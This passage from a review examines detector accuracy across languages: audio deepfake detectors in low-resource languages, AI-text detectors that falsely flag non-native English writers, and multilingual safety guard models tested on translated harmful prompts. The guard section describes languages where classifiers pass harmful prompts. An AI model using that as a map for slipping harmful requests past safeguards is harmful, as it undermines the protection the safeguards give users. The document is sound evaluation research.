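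The detectors with the highest rates are somewhat suspect, because the top four in the table all had EERs between 33% and 41% on the pooled collections. This means that, at the thresholds used here, they wrongly flagged about a third or more of the genuine speech in those collections, nearly all of which was in English or Chinese. How often they would flag genuine speech in Chechen is unknown.

Borodin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They left out genuine recordings from other collections because those would have differed from the fakes in microphone, room and subject matter, and a detector could have used those differences to tell the two apart. A valid test would need genuine recordings that match the fakes in language, speaker, text and recording channel. Making these in 66 languages would be a lot of work, but without them the results can't show how often detectors mistake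 genuine speech for fake.

### A contest with genuine speech

Other researchers have tested detectors on both genuine and fake speech. The such test covering the most languages was a 2026 contest, which Xie, Cheng and colleagues organised and then analysed in *AT-ADD* (2026). All entrants trained their detectors on the same recordings. The organisers then tested the detectors on 146,346 clips, in which the fakes came from generators missing from the training data.

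The test clips cover 94 languages, and Xie and colleagues analysed the 58 with at least 20 genuine and 20 fake clips. They call a language low-resource if the contest's training and development data include fewer than 100 clips of it, and high-resource if they include at least 1,000. This is a different definition from the one in LRLspoof, and a more relevant one for a detector, because it measures how much of a language the entrants had to work with. Twenty-six languages were low-resource and only six were high-resource. The scores are macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for fakes and another for genuine clips:

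| | Low-resource | Medium | High-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the top five entries | 81.7% | 82.8% | 86.8% |
| Winner | 90.2% | (not given) | 91.8% |

More data went with better performance, but only weakly. Across the 58 languages, the correlation between the number of clips and the average score of the top five entries was 0.21, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. If there were no relation, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would still arise by chance roughly one time in nine. The winner did 1.7 points better in high-resource languages than in low-resource ones, compared with 3.5 to 7.5 points for the other four. The winner combined three detectors, all built on a large pretrained speech model, and trained them on a wide range of simulated noise, compression and playback.

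The scores for individual languages are rough, since one mistake among 20 genuine clips changes the false-positive rate by five percentage points. Xie and colleagues also warn that the mix of generators, sources and recording conditions differs between languages.

Those other factors mattered more than language. The top five entries caught nearly all the fakes from most generators, but on average only 73% of those from the generator BigVGAN. On genuine speech from 3D-Speaker, a collection that was not in the training data, the best of the five wrongly flagged 20% of recordings and the worst flagged 83%. All five did substantially better on genuine speech from most of the other sources. Testing on LRLspoof could not have revealed false alarms like these in any language.

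### The same generators in new languages

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of language is to let a detector train on every generator in the test but only some of the languages. Huang and colleagues did this with part of SpeechFake, a dataset of more than three million fakes. They trained two detectors on English and Chinese and tested them in 46 languages. The first, AASIST, learned only from the labelled examples. The second added a speech model called XLSR, whose developers had pretrained it on unlabelled recordings in many languages. These are some of the EERs:

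| Test language | AASIST | XLSR with AASIST |
|---|---|---|
| English (in training) | 0.6% | 0.15% |
| Chinese (in training) | 3.5% | 0.29% |
| Korean | 3.5% | 0.03% |
| Spanish | 3.7% | 0.12% |
| French | 9.7% | 0.42% |
| Hindi | 20.3% | 0.98% |
| 37 smaller languages combined | 4.9% | 0.23% |

Language can strongly affect detection even when the generators are familiar. AASIST's EER in Hindi was more than 30 times its EER in English. But pretraining on many languages removed nearly all of the problem, even though the labelled examples were only in English and Chinese. This is encouraging for low-resource languages, since unlabelled recordings are much easier to collect than matched sets of real and fake speech.

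AASIST did better on the 37 smaller languages than on French or Hindi, so the smaller languages were again not the hardest. The choice of generators may be responsible here too. Huang and colleagues used six, and EdgeTTS covers the most languages, so many of the smaller languages probably have fakes from fewer generators. A single threshold for all 46 languages would probably have produced larger differences than these EERs show.

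Girish, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Indic-CodecFake meets SATYAM*, matched real and fake speech even more closely. They took genuine recordings in 12 Indian languages and passed each through neural audio codecs, programs that compress speech into a short code and rebuild it. Many new speech generators produce their output with such codecs. The rebuilt version counts as the fake, so every fake has the same speaker, words and background noise as its genuine original. (One drawback is that a detector trained this way might also flag a genuine voice message that an app had compressed with a neural codec.)

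An AASIST detector trained on similar fakes in English had an EER of 10% in English and 40% on the Indian recordings. After training on the Indian recordings, its EER on them was 12%. The English and Indian collections differ in more than language, but Girish and colleagues also ran tests within the Indian collection. When they trained AASIST on six of the languages and tested it on the rest, its EERs were 27% and 31% for two different splits. Training on Indo-European languages such as Hindi and testing on Dravidian ones such as Tamil gave 33%, and the reverse gave 39%. Some of the increase may come from having fewer recordings to train on, but these results are hard to explain without some effect of language, at least for a detector without multilingual pretraining. SATYAM, a larger system that Girish and colleagues built on two pretrained speech models, stayed below 9% in all these splits.

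*Bridging the SEA Gap* (Phukan, Girish and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to Hindi, Tamil, Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Malay. Detectors trained mainly on English again did poorly, and adding these languages to the training data helped.

### Error rates above 50%

Detectors look even worse in a frequently cited result on Indian languages. In 2025, Sharma, Ekbote and Gupta released IndicSynth, a dataset of about 4,000 hours of synthetic speech in 12 Indian languages. As Rai, Kumar J and colleagues (2026) recount in *Evaluating Pre-trained Speech Encoders for Spontaneous Speech Detection*, two well-known detectors had EERs above 50% in most of these languages, compared with less than 1% on ASVspoof 2019, a standard English test.

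Rai and colleagues describe this as near-chance performance, but random guessing gives an EER of 50%, so an EER well above that is worse than chance. Such a detector responds to a real difference between fake and genuine speech, but tends to score the fakes as more genuine. Reversing all its verdicts would therefore improve it. An EER of 60%, for example, would become 40%.

This could happen if a detector trained on clean studio recordings learned to treat background noise as a sign of fake speech. It would then misclassify most clips in a test that combined noisy genuine recordings from Indian homes with clean synthetic speech. The cause would be recording conditions, not language. A researcher can also make a good detector appear to fail by reading its scores the wrong way round.

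Some published EERs are so far above 50% that a mistake seems likely. Girish and colleagues also tested general-purpose models that answer questions about audio, and report an EER of 98.3% for one called Pengi, which they attribute to its lack of training on speech. But a model with no ability to detect fake speech should have an EER of about 50%. If the figure is right, reversing Pengi's answers would give an EER of 1.7%, better than the 3.3% of SATYAM, the system they propose.

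### Does the training language matter?

A difference in language between training and test data may not be the main obstacle for detectors. In *DeepFense*, El Kheir, Das and colleagues (2026) trained 96 detectors, using 16 designs and six training sets, and ran them all on 13 test sets, mostly in English and Chinese. The detectors trained on HABLA, which is entirely in Spanish, had an average EER of 25.2%, the second lowest of the six training sets. Those trained on the English ASVspoof 2019 data averaged 28.2%.

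Detectors trained on Chinese, by contrast, failed even in Chinese. Their average EER was 50.8% overall and 50.6% on the Chinese test sets, where detectors trained on the English fakes in the CodecFake dataset averaged 28.4%. El Kheir and colleagues blame a mismatch in the methods used to make the fakes, and warn against assuming that training data in the right language is enough. The warning is reasonable, but I think this case is weak evidence for it, because the detectors also did badly on the test set from their own training dataset. One of them averaged 60.4%, so something may have been reversed here too.

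Huang and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the other direction. On ASVspoof 2019, an English test, their AASIST detector had an EER of 16.6% when trained on Chinese and 30.7% when trained on English. The Chinese and English training sets contained different mixes of generators.

Rai and colleagues' own experiment shows more clearly that generators matter, because they trained and tested in Indian languages. They trained a small classifier on 800 fakes per language and tested it on IndicSynth fakes from two new generators. When all 800 came from one generator, it caught between 8% and 29% of the new fakes, depending on the generator. When the 800 were split evenly among four generators, it caught 51% and wrongly flagged less than 1% of genuine speech. Variety helped a great deal, but the classifier still missed about half of the new fakes even though it had trained on Indian languages.

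El Kheir and colleagues also compared results across 23 languages. After training on CodecFake, each detector's EER was 25 to 31 percentage points higher in its worst language than in its best. German, which has plenty of recorded speech, was consistently difficult, with EERs of around 29% to 36%, while Bulgarian, Estonian and Maltese were easy. El Kheir and colleagues suspect that synthetic voices in those three languages still have obvious flaws, which fits the explanation suggested above for LRLspoof. Irish was easy for some detectors, with an EER of about 6%, but one detector had an EER of 43%.

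*BabelFake* (Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach, 2026) has the most carefully balanced data for video with sound. The researchers recruited 496 people from 45 countries to record themselves at home in English, German, French, Italian or Spanish, with about 100 people per language. They made fakes in every language with the same 11 video methods and four voice-cloning programs. No language was consistently harder for the detectors than the others. The best detector's AUC ranged from 78% to 84% across the five languages and was highest in Spanish. Another detector did best in English after training on one dataset and best in Italian after training on another.

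All five are major European languages, so BabelFake can't show how detectors would do in Khmer or Hausa. The best detector's AUC varied about as much between languages (6.3 points) as between participants who identified as White and everyone else (6.4 points).

### Subtracting the language

Where language does cause errors, one remedy is to remove information about it before the detector decides. In *Language Orthogonalization for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kim, Um and Kim (2026) propose a simple way to do this without recordings in the new language.

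1. A pretrained speech model turns each recording into a list of 2,048 numbers, *x*. These contain clues to fakery, but they also reflect the language.
2. A second model, built to identify languages, turns the same recording into 256 numbers, *g*. Similar languages have similar numbers.
3. Using only genuine speech in the training languages, find the table of weights *W* that best predicts *x* from *g*. In practice this means minimising

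 (sum of squared differences between *x* and *gW*) + λ × (sum of squared weights)

 where the second term, with λ = 0.1, keeps the weights small.
4. For every recording, real or fake, subtract the prediction: *x* − *gW*.
5. Train an ordinary classifier on what remains.

Suppose one of the 2,048 numbers is usually about 0.5 in Thai and 0.2 in Hindi. If a detector has learned from Hindi that values above 0.4 indicate a fake, it will flag most Thai speakers. After the subtraction, typical genuine speech is close to zero in both languages, and a value of 0.3 is unusual in either. Because *g* represents languages on a continuous scale rather than by name, the same weights can be used for a language absent from training. Fitting the weights only to genuine speech reduces the risk that the subtraction also removes signs of fakery.

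Kim and colleagues tested this in the same six Asian languages as Phukan and colleagues, with six pretrained speech models and every possible choice of training languages. These are the average EERs in the languages left out of training:

| Training languages | Without subtraction | With subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| Four | 5.4% | 4.8% |
| Three | 7.1% | 6.2% |
| Two | 9.8% | 8.2% |
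| One | 14.7% | 12.4% |

The subtraction reduced the average EER by 9% to 17% of its original value, and it helped with all six speech models. It worked best between distant languages. With the XLSR model and a single training language, it reduced the EER from 11.7% to 9.2% when one language was South Asian and the other South-East Asian. Between neighbours such as Thai and Vietnamese, where transfer was already good, it raised the EER from 3.3% to 4.1%, evidently because it removes some information that is useful when the languages are alike.

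Training on more varied languages had a larger effect than the subtraction. When the same model was trained on two languages from the same region, its EER was 10.8%, which the subtraction reduced to 6.4%. When it was trained on one language from South Asia and one from South-East Asia, its EER was 3.0% before any subtraction. Developers should therefore first try to collect labelled speech in a second, unrelated language, and use the subtraction if they can't.

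Kim and colleagues report only EERs. The subtraction brings genuine speech in different languages closer together inside the model, so it might also make a borrowed threshold more reliable, but they didn't test that. A natural next step would be to run the method at a fixed threshold on LRLspoof and some genuine speech in the same languages.

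## AI-text detectors and people who write English as a second language

AI-text detectors can be less accurate for some writers than others even within one language, because a second-language writer's English often differs from a native speaker's. Universities and journals use these detectors to look for machine-written work, so a false positive can lead to an accusation of cheating. The best-known evidence of this disparity is a small study from 2023, and later tests support only part of its findings.

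### Seven detectors in March 2023

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven popular detectors on 91 TOEFL essays and 88 essays by American eighth-graders, who are usually 13 or 14. The TOEFL is a test of English for non-native speakers, and these practice or exam essays came from a Chinese educational website. They dated from 2020 or earlier, so ChatGPT can't have written them. The team worked at Stanford University and declared no conflict of interest.

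On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and at least one detector flagged 89 of them.

Liang and colleagues show the rates for individual detectors in a chart. *The Algorithm Grading Your Words*, a student's analysis of their published data, gives TOEFL rates of 75.8% for Originality.AI, 51.6% for GPTZero and 48.4% for ZeroGPT. If these figures and the overall average are right, the other four detectors (from OpenAI, Crossplag, Sapling and Quill.org) averaged about 63%.

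These gaps are far too large to be due to chance, but the two groups differ in more than their first language. Someone practising for an exam may write in a more formulaic way than a 13-year-old in any language. Liang and colleagues call their work a pilot study and say larger and more varied samples may be needed.

### Perplexity

Their explanation is that many detectors flag text that a language model finds predictable. A language model reads a text one word (or piece of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next word. Perplexity summarises how surprising the actual words were:

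perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

Here *p*₁ is the probability the model assigned to the first word, and so on for all *n* words. Suppose the text is "Education plays an important role". After "Education", the model assigns "plays" a probability of 25%, then "an" 40%, "important" 20% and "role" 50%. The product of these probabilities is 0.01, and the perplexity of the four words is 3.2. If the writer had chosen "outsized" instead of "important", and the model had assigned it only 0.2% with the other probabilities unchanged, the perplexity would be 10, the same as for a choice between ten equally likely words.

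Language models tend to choose likely words, so their text usually has low perplexity. So does text by people with a small vocabulary, because they repeat common words such as "important." A detector that flags all text below a certain perplexity can't distinguish between the two.

The TOEFL essays were more predictable. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) measured both sets again with a newer language model. The averages correspond to perplexities of about 12 for the TOEFL essays and 20 for the American ones. If the logarithms of the scores follow bell curves, a random TOEFL essay is more predictable than a random American one about 80% of the time.

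Liang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the abstracts of 1,574 machine learning papers from just before ChatGPT's release. Authors based in countries where English isn't the native language wrote more predictable abstracts. This evidence is weaker because the *p*-value of 0.035 comes from a one-sided test (a two-sided test would give about 0.07) and because where people work is only a rough guide to their first language.

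Text can have low perplexity for reasons other than a small vocabulary. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) recounts that several detectors flagged the US Constitution as AI-generated. The Constitution presumably appears so often in language models' training data that they can predict nearly every word.

### Richer and plainer wording

To test the explanation, Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to give the TOEFL essays the word choices of a native speaker, and to simplify the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them. These are the average shares that the seven detectors flagged:

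| | Original | Reworded by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| TOEFL essays, made richer | 61.2% | 11.8% |
| American essays, made plainer | 5.2% | 56.7% |

Perplexity rose for the TOEFL essays and fell for the American ones, as the explanation predicts. The TOEFL result is much more convincing. ChatGPT's involvement should have made those essays more likely to be flagged, but it made them less likely to be. The American result is hard to interpret, because ChatGPT had rewritten those essays and a detector that flagged them was partly right.

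### Turnitin and the GRE

Turnitin, whose widely used detector was not among the seven that Liang and colleagues tested, replied that its product had no such bias on longer texts. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin found a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than 300 words, its recommended minimum. This is plausible, since an average over few words is less reliable, but Turnitin was evaluating its own product.

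A more informative reply came from ETS, which runs both the TOEFL and the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. In *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment* (2024), Yang Jiang and three ETS colleagues trained detectors on GRE essays and essays by ChatGPT. The detectors were right almost 100% of the time, and the researchers found no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. ETS has an interest in showing that it can detect cheating on its own exams, but it also had far better data than Liang and colleagues did, because its essays by native and non-native speakers came from the same test.

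These detectors also used perplexity, so using it doesn't inevitably lead to bias. Whether it does probably depends on how the detector uses it. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) describes a later ETS detector that measures the perplexity of the whole essay and how it varies from sentence to sentence, and learns from real exam essays which combinations suggest AI. Unlike a fixed cutoff based on other text, a detector trained this way can learn how predictable genuine second-language essays usually are.

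Hao, who also worked on the GRE study, warns that exams are an unusually easy case because everyone answers a known question under supervision and the examiners have plenty of genuine answers for comparison. He writes that detection in open settings remains unsolved. So the GRE result shows that a detector can be fair to second-language writers, but not that a commercial detector is fair when a university runs it on coursework.

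### The same essays, two years later

Al Ali and colleagues ran Liang's essays through Plagramme, a newer commercial detector. It wrongly flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays (23.1%) and none of the American ones. This is a clear improvement on the best of the seven detectors in 2023, which had flagged about 48% of the TOEFL essays.

The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Al Ali and colleagues chose Plagramme because it did well in an informal comparison, so it may be better than a typical detector. The essays have also been public since 2023, so any company could have used them to adjust its detector.

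Perplexity doesn't explain the remaining gap. Within these essays, Plagramme's scores had almost no correlation with predictability (at most 0.04, and in the wrong direction). Something else about the TOEFL essays causes the false positives, and nobody knows what. It could be a feature of second-language English or of exam essays.

### Manuscripts before and after editing

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 detectors on 135,389 academic documents by non-native writers. It compared each original with a version edited by a native speaker, rather than comparing different people. Two of the researchers work at Chung-Ang University in South Korea, and the third works at Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the documents. None of the detectors is a Wordvice product.

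The table gives false-positive rates for seven of the detectors on documents from 2018 to 2022, nearly all from before ChatGPT. The last column shows how often some of them flag human text in RAID, a large general benchmark, at a threshold of 0.5. Those figures appear in *Who Writes What* (Li and Wan, 2025).

| Detector | Original manuscripts | Edited manuscripts | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLTR | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
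| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% | 2.9% or 6.6% (two versions) |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% | 3.5% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% | 23.2% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% | – |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% | – |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Park and colleagues included no manuscripts by native speakers, so a high rate of flagged manuscripts isn't evidence of bias. GLTR flags almost all human writing because of its threshold. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, which compare probabilities from language models in more elaborate ways than plain perplexity does, flag these manuscripts about as often as general text. Binoculars almost never flagged human writing as AI-generated.

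RoBERTa and RADAR look much worse on the manuscripts than on RAID. But editing by a native speaker barely helped, so second-language wording is probably not the main reason. The detectors may do badly on academic prose in general. Accidentally swapping the labels "human" and "AI" would also produce such a result, since it would turn a rate of 6.9% into 93.1%.

The effect of editing is the most useful part. If awkward or limited English caused the false positives, professional editing should reduce them. With MAGE it did, but with Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+ it increased them by about six or seven points. The same correction can thus protect a writer from one detector and expose them to another. (Park and colleagues give different sizes for some of these changes in different tables, but the directions for these three agree.)

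Two other large tests provide less evidence about false accusations than one might expect. Li and Wan, at Peking University, ran nine detectors on 5,138 essays, nearly all by Asian learners of English, and on 12 AI-written imitations of each. For almost every detector, accuracy varied with the writers' proficiency and language background. But accuracy here mostly reflects how well the detectors recognised the imitations, which outnumbered the human essays 12 to one. The test also had few native speakers for comparison, only 73 of the 2,569 writers.

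In *BAID*, Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025) tested four open-source detectors on more than 200,000 texts grouped by dialect, age and other characteristics. They work for Superhuman, the company behind Grammarly, which offers its own detector. They mainly found low detection rates for underrepresented groups, meaning that the detectors missed AI text written in those groups' styles. Liang and colleagues reported the opposite error.

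### Polishing and translation

In 2023, having ChatGPT improve an essay's wording helped it pass as human. Liang and colleagues noted that second-language writers might therefore need AI to avoid being accused of using it. Such polishing no longer seems to work. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) discusses a study of letters to journals in which 97% to 100% of the originals passed as human, but 75% to 85% were flagged after ChatGPT had polished them.

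Detector scores also depend on which AI tool edited the text. In *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, Ahmad Pratama of Stony Brook University used two models to improve the readability of human-written abstracts. GPTZero gave the abstracts edited by Gemini 2.0 Pro an average AI probability of 55.5%, compared with 19.8% for those edited by ChatGPT o1.

Detectors can also mistake machine-translated human writing for AI text. In *Testing of detection tools for AI-generated text* (2023), Weber-Wulff and colleagues ran 14 tools on nine texts that people had written in English and nine that people had written in another language and software had translated. The tools wrongly flagged an average of 2.4% of the first group and 11.1% of the second. GPTZero made all three errors on the texts written in English and six of the 14 errors on the translated ones, while Turnitin made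 none. These rates are rough because there were so few texts.

Whether it is an error to flag text that AI has polished or translated depends on the rules, since AI did contribute to the wording. Second-language writers have more reason to use AI for these tasks. If a journal allows this, a detector that treated everyone's unaided prose identically would still wrongly flag these writers more often.

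### Czech and other languages

Al Ali and colleagues ran their main experiment in Czech and found the opposite of the English pattern. Essays by people who had studied Czech for at least two years had a typical perplexity of about 32, compared with 24 for essays by native schoolchildren. The learners probably had smaller vocabularies, which lowers perplexity, but they also misspelt words and got some of Czech's many word endings wrong, which raises perplexity because mistakes are harder for a language model to predict. This might also explain why editing raised some detectors' scores in English, since editing removes mistakes that make text look human.

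Plagramme flagged two of 100 essays by Czech learners and one of 100 by native pupils. Among more advanced writers, it flagged none of 29 essays by learners and one of 29 by native speakers. These samples are too small to rule out a difference of a few percentage points, but a gap like the one on Liang's essays would have been obvious.

The researchers also trained their own detectors. One appeared biased against learners because the native pupils' essays contained non-breaking spaces, an invisible character that the detector treated as a sign of human writing. It wrongly flagged 48% of the learners' essays and 28% of the native pupils'. When the researchers used ordinary spaces instead, it wrongly flagged 58% of the native essays.

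*Detecting LLM-Generated Text in Computing Education* (2023) found that every AI-text detector it tested was less accurate in languages other than English. In Czech, Plagramme now misses only 1% to 4% of general texts by two OpenAI models, but 35% of those by Meta's Llama. Al Ali and colleagues also cite a 2023 benchmark of news articles in which detectors trained on English, Spanish and Russian still scored above 0.85 on F1 in Czech.

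Czech is hardly a low-resource language, however, since it has a large national corpus and its own pretrained language model. Comparable tests of native and second-language writers in languages such as Khmer or Hausa seem to be lacking. Perplexity may be a particularly poor guide in such languages. A model trained on little text in a language will assign high perplexity to all text in it, including text that a better model generated, so a cutoff chosen for English would miss most machine-generated text.

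### How much of the 2023 finding remains

Older estimates of false-positive rates are still being cited. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review about medical students, reports median false-positive rates of 55.7% for non-native writers and 3.2% for native writers across six experiments. It concludes that non-native students are about 17 times as likely to be falsely accused. A single ratio can't describe all detectors, because their false-positive rates on the same manuscripts range from 0% to 100%.

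The 61% average describes seven products as they were in March 2023, most of which relied on GPT-2, already an old language model. The perplexity explanation fits detectors that flag text when its predictability passes a fixed cutoff. It doesn't fit Plagramme, and the GRE study shows that even detectors using perplexity can avoid the bias. The Czech results also show that detectors are not always biased against second-language writing.

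Some detectors still wrongly flag certain second-language English far more often than native English, and the reasons are no longer clear. A university can't tell whether a detector has this problem from its type or overall accuracy. It could find out by running the detector on a few hundred essays that its own native and non-native English-speaking students wrote before ChatGPT was released, and comparing the false-positive rates for the two groups.

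## Guard models tested on translated prompts

When a guard model labels a prompt or response unsafe, the application can block it or send it to a person for review. Unlike an AI-text detector, a guard has to judge a text's meaning rather than its style, so one guard could in principle work in any language. Developers usually test this by translating English prompts. Recent guards catch most of the harmful prompts in these tests, but at least one wrongly flags more than half of the harmless prompts in Hindi and Thai. Translated prompts may also be easier to classify than the prompts people actually write.

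### One boundary for many languages

Most labelled examples of harmful prompts are in English. A guard trained on them can still work in Hindi if it is built on a multilingual encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a long list of numbers. One widely used encoder, XLM-R, learned from unlabelled text in 100 languages. Sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers, whatever their language. The guard learns to use these numbers to separate safe English prompts from unsafe ones. If the Hindi translation of a prompt gets numbers close enough to the original's, the guard classifies both the same way, even though it was never trained on a labelled Hindi example.

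The match is never perfect. If all Hindi sentences are shifted slightly towards the unsafe side, the guard will flag more harmless Hindi prompts, as happened to Group B in the earlier invented example. A shift towards the safe side will make it miss more harmful ones.

Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OmniGuard*, measured how well translations match inside an ordinary language model, Llama 3.3. Such a model processes text in layers, each of which produces its own list of numbers. For each layer they calculated

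U-score = average similarity of translated pairs − average similarity of unrelated pairs

where similarity is 1 if two lists point in the same direction. If translations averaged 0.8 and unrelated sentences 0.3, for example, the U-score would be 0.5. It peaked at layer 57 of 81. They then trained a small classifier on the numbers from that layer, using 2,800 labelled prompts and their translations. On Ukrainian posts it was right 73% of the time, compared with 51% for a classifier that used the last layer.

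OmniGuard averaged 86% accuracy across 53 languages, but this mostly reflects how many harmful prompts it caught. It caught about 94% of the prompts in four multilingual collections. These collections seem to contain only harmful prompts, because another classifier that flagged almost nothing scored close to zero on all four. OmniGuard's accuracy was 69% on Thai tweets and 73% on Ukrainian posts, both of which include harmless text.

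A guard model's performance in a language depends heavily on how well its underlying model handles that language. OmniGuard generally did better in languages where Llama was better at telling positive from negative reviews. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models that choose between fixed answers, for example to judge whether a text is harmful. The eight built on the base model Qwen3.8 were all 14 to 18 percentage points less accurate in Tamil than in English, while the other 17 lost 3 to 6 points.

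### Five classifiers in 18 languages

Vajjala (2025), in *The Problem with Safety Classification is not just the Models*, compared Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma, two sizes of IBM's Granite Guardian and OpenAI's moderation service. All five seem to have learned from English examples only. The prompts came from four collections, which together cover 18 languages:

| Collection | Prompts | Languages used | Source of the non-English prompts |
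|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 315 per language | 10 | Native speakers translated them |
| XSafety | About 2,800 per language | 10 | Software translated them and people checked |
| Aya Red-teaming | About 900 per language | 8 | Written separately for each language |
| RTP-LX | – | 10 | People translated or adapted them |

The first three collections are supposed to contain only harmful prompts, so the share a classifier flags is its detection rate. Every classifier's rate varied between languages, though Vajjala shows the rates only in charts, without printing the numbers. The Granite Guardian models did best overall. Llama Guard 3 did badly even though its list of harms is the broadest of the five. ShieldGemma and the OpenAI service cover fewer kinds of harm than the collections do, which partly explains the harmful prompts they missed.

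MultiJail has the same prompts in every language, so it can also be used to check whether a classifier gives a prompt and its translations the same label. Vajjala lists seven harmful prompts that the smaller Granite Guardian flagged in English but passed in at least one of the other nine languages. It passed 24 of the 63 translations, including the Bengali, Javanese, Korean, Swahili and Vietnamese versions of a question about setting someone on fire. Vajjala picked these prompts to illustrate the problem, so 24 in 63 isn't a typical miss rate, and the paper gives no overall figure for consistency. Korean accounts for four of the misses, as many as Swahili, while Arabic and Chinese account for none, so the size of a language doesn't fully explain the pattern.

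*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) reports a much more dramatic figure, with only 12.8% agreement across 12 South Asian languages on identical prompts. This figure is for language models, not guards, and agreement among 12 languages is a demanding standard. If agreement means that all 12 must match, and each language independently gave the usual result 84% of the time, they would all match on only about 12% of prompts.

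RTP-LX also contains safe prompts, and Vajjala used it to test the two Granite Guardian models. Both tended to flag safe prompts as harmful. The gap between their accuracy on unsafe and safe prompts was much larger in Swahili, Thai and Hindi than in better-resourced languages. Their good results on the other three collections therefore came partly from flagging too much, which doesn't lower scores on a test made only of harmful prompts.

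Some of the prompts labelled harmful aren't clearly harmful. MultiJail includes "Who are the people getting married?" and XSafety includes a question about whether using a phone for a long time harms eyesight. A classifier that passes these prompts is marked wrong. Such labelling mistakes could be common. In *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the company Astroware AI reviewed 1,420 of its guard's apparent errors on English tests and concluded that 77% of the apparent misses were labelling mistakes, compared with 3% of the apparent false alarms. The company was applying its own rules to its own product, so the exact share is open to doubt, but Vajjala's examples make the general point credible. Translating a test usually copies such mistakes into every language.

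### PolyGuard and Nemotron Safety Guard

Training guard models on more languages is the obvious remedy, and reported coverage is now 17 languages for PolyGuard and 119 for Qwen3Guard. However, their multilingual training data relies heavily on machine translation from English, as *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) points out.

Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained their guard, *PolyGuard*, on 1.91 million examples. About 1.47 million were machine-translated from an English collection called WildGuardMix, and the rest came from real conversations with chatbots. Their test set, PolyGuardPrompts, has 29,000 items translated from the test portion of WildGuardMix. On its harmful prompts, the best version of PolyGuard scored an F1 of 87.1%, compared with 68.0% for Llama Guard 3, but PolyGuard had been trained on very similar material. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard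 2.0*, report the best score so far on the test's harmful responses, 83.1%, but they also trained their multilingual guard on PolyGuard's data.

Tests from other sources are more informative. These are F1 scores in English and in several languages together:

| Guard | RTP-LX, English | RTP-LX, multilingual | OpenAI Moderation, English | OpenAI Moderation, multilingual | MultiJail, English | MultiJail, multilingual |
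|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 91.3% | 83.2% | 74.4% | 69.5% | 93.9% | 86.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 48.5% | 44.9% | 78.7% | 74.0% | 79.9% | 78.1% |
| DuoGuard | 91.8% | 50.5% | 70.9% | 49.4% | 89.2% | 41.8% |

PolyGuard scored 5 to 8 points lower in other languages than in English. DuoGuard, a smaller guard that also has multilingual training, scored 21 to 47 points lower. Llama Guard 3 had the smallest drop, but on RTP-LX this was because it did badly even in English, so a small gap between languages doesn't mean a guard is good. The scores don't show whether PolyGuard's drop came from misses or false alarms.

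Nvidia's Nemotron Safety Guard v3 tries to make the translated examples fit other cultures. Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, describe how they turned an English dataset into 386,661 examples in nine languages:

1. A language model picked out the examples tied to a particular culture, about a quarter of the total.
2. Another model rewrote these for each target culture, still in English. A question about getting a fake Social Security card to find work might become one about a fake Aadhaar card, India's identity document, to get a SIM card.
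3. Several models voted on whether each rewritten example was harmful. Joshi and colleagues kept it only if the majority agreed with the original label.
4. Google Translate translated everything into eight languages.
5. Software translated the results back into English, and an English guard labelled both English versions. Joshi and colleagues kept an example only if the two labels matched.

The last step translates the text back into English and is meant to catch translations that change the label. In the paper's example, a question about picking a lock comes back from Hindi as a harmless question about opening one. But the check compares only English text, so a stiff, word-for-word translation that no Hindi speaker would write can pass easily, because software can readily translate it back. The cultural rewriting was sometimes superficial, and some examples were left unchanged.

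Joshi and colleagues report that Nemotron's multilingual score was 31% higher than that of Nvidia's earlier English guard, but only 1.3% higher than PolyGuard's. They also found that it performed about as well in languages it wasn't trained on. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) later compared PolyGuard and Nemotron on six multilingual benchmarks and found average F1 scores of 0.77 and 0.76, respectively. Nemotron matched PolyGuard with about a fifth as many training examples, though it isn't clear how much the cultural rewriting contributed.

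### CREST: 13 languages to cover 100

Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, used the encoder's map much more directly, to choose training languages. They translated MultiJail into 100 languages, ran every prompt through XLM-R, and averaged the positions of each language's prompts to get one point per language. They then used k-means, a standard clustering method, to sort the 100 points into eight groups of neighbours. They chose one or two well-resourced languages from each group, 13 in all: English, German, Spanish, Russian, Czech, Finnish, Hindi, Tamil, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Swahili and Filipino. They trained XLM-R as a guard on machine translations of about 30,000 labelled examples into these languages.

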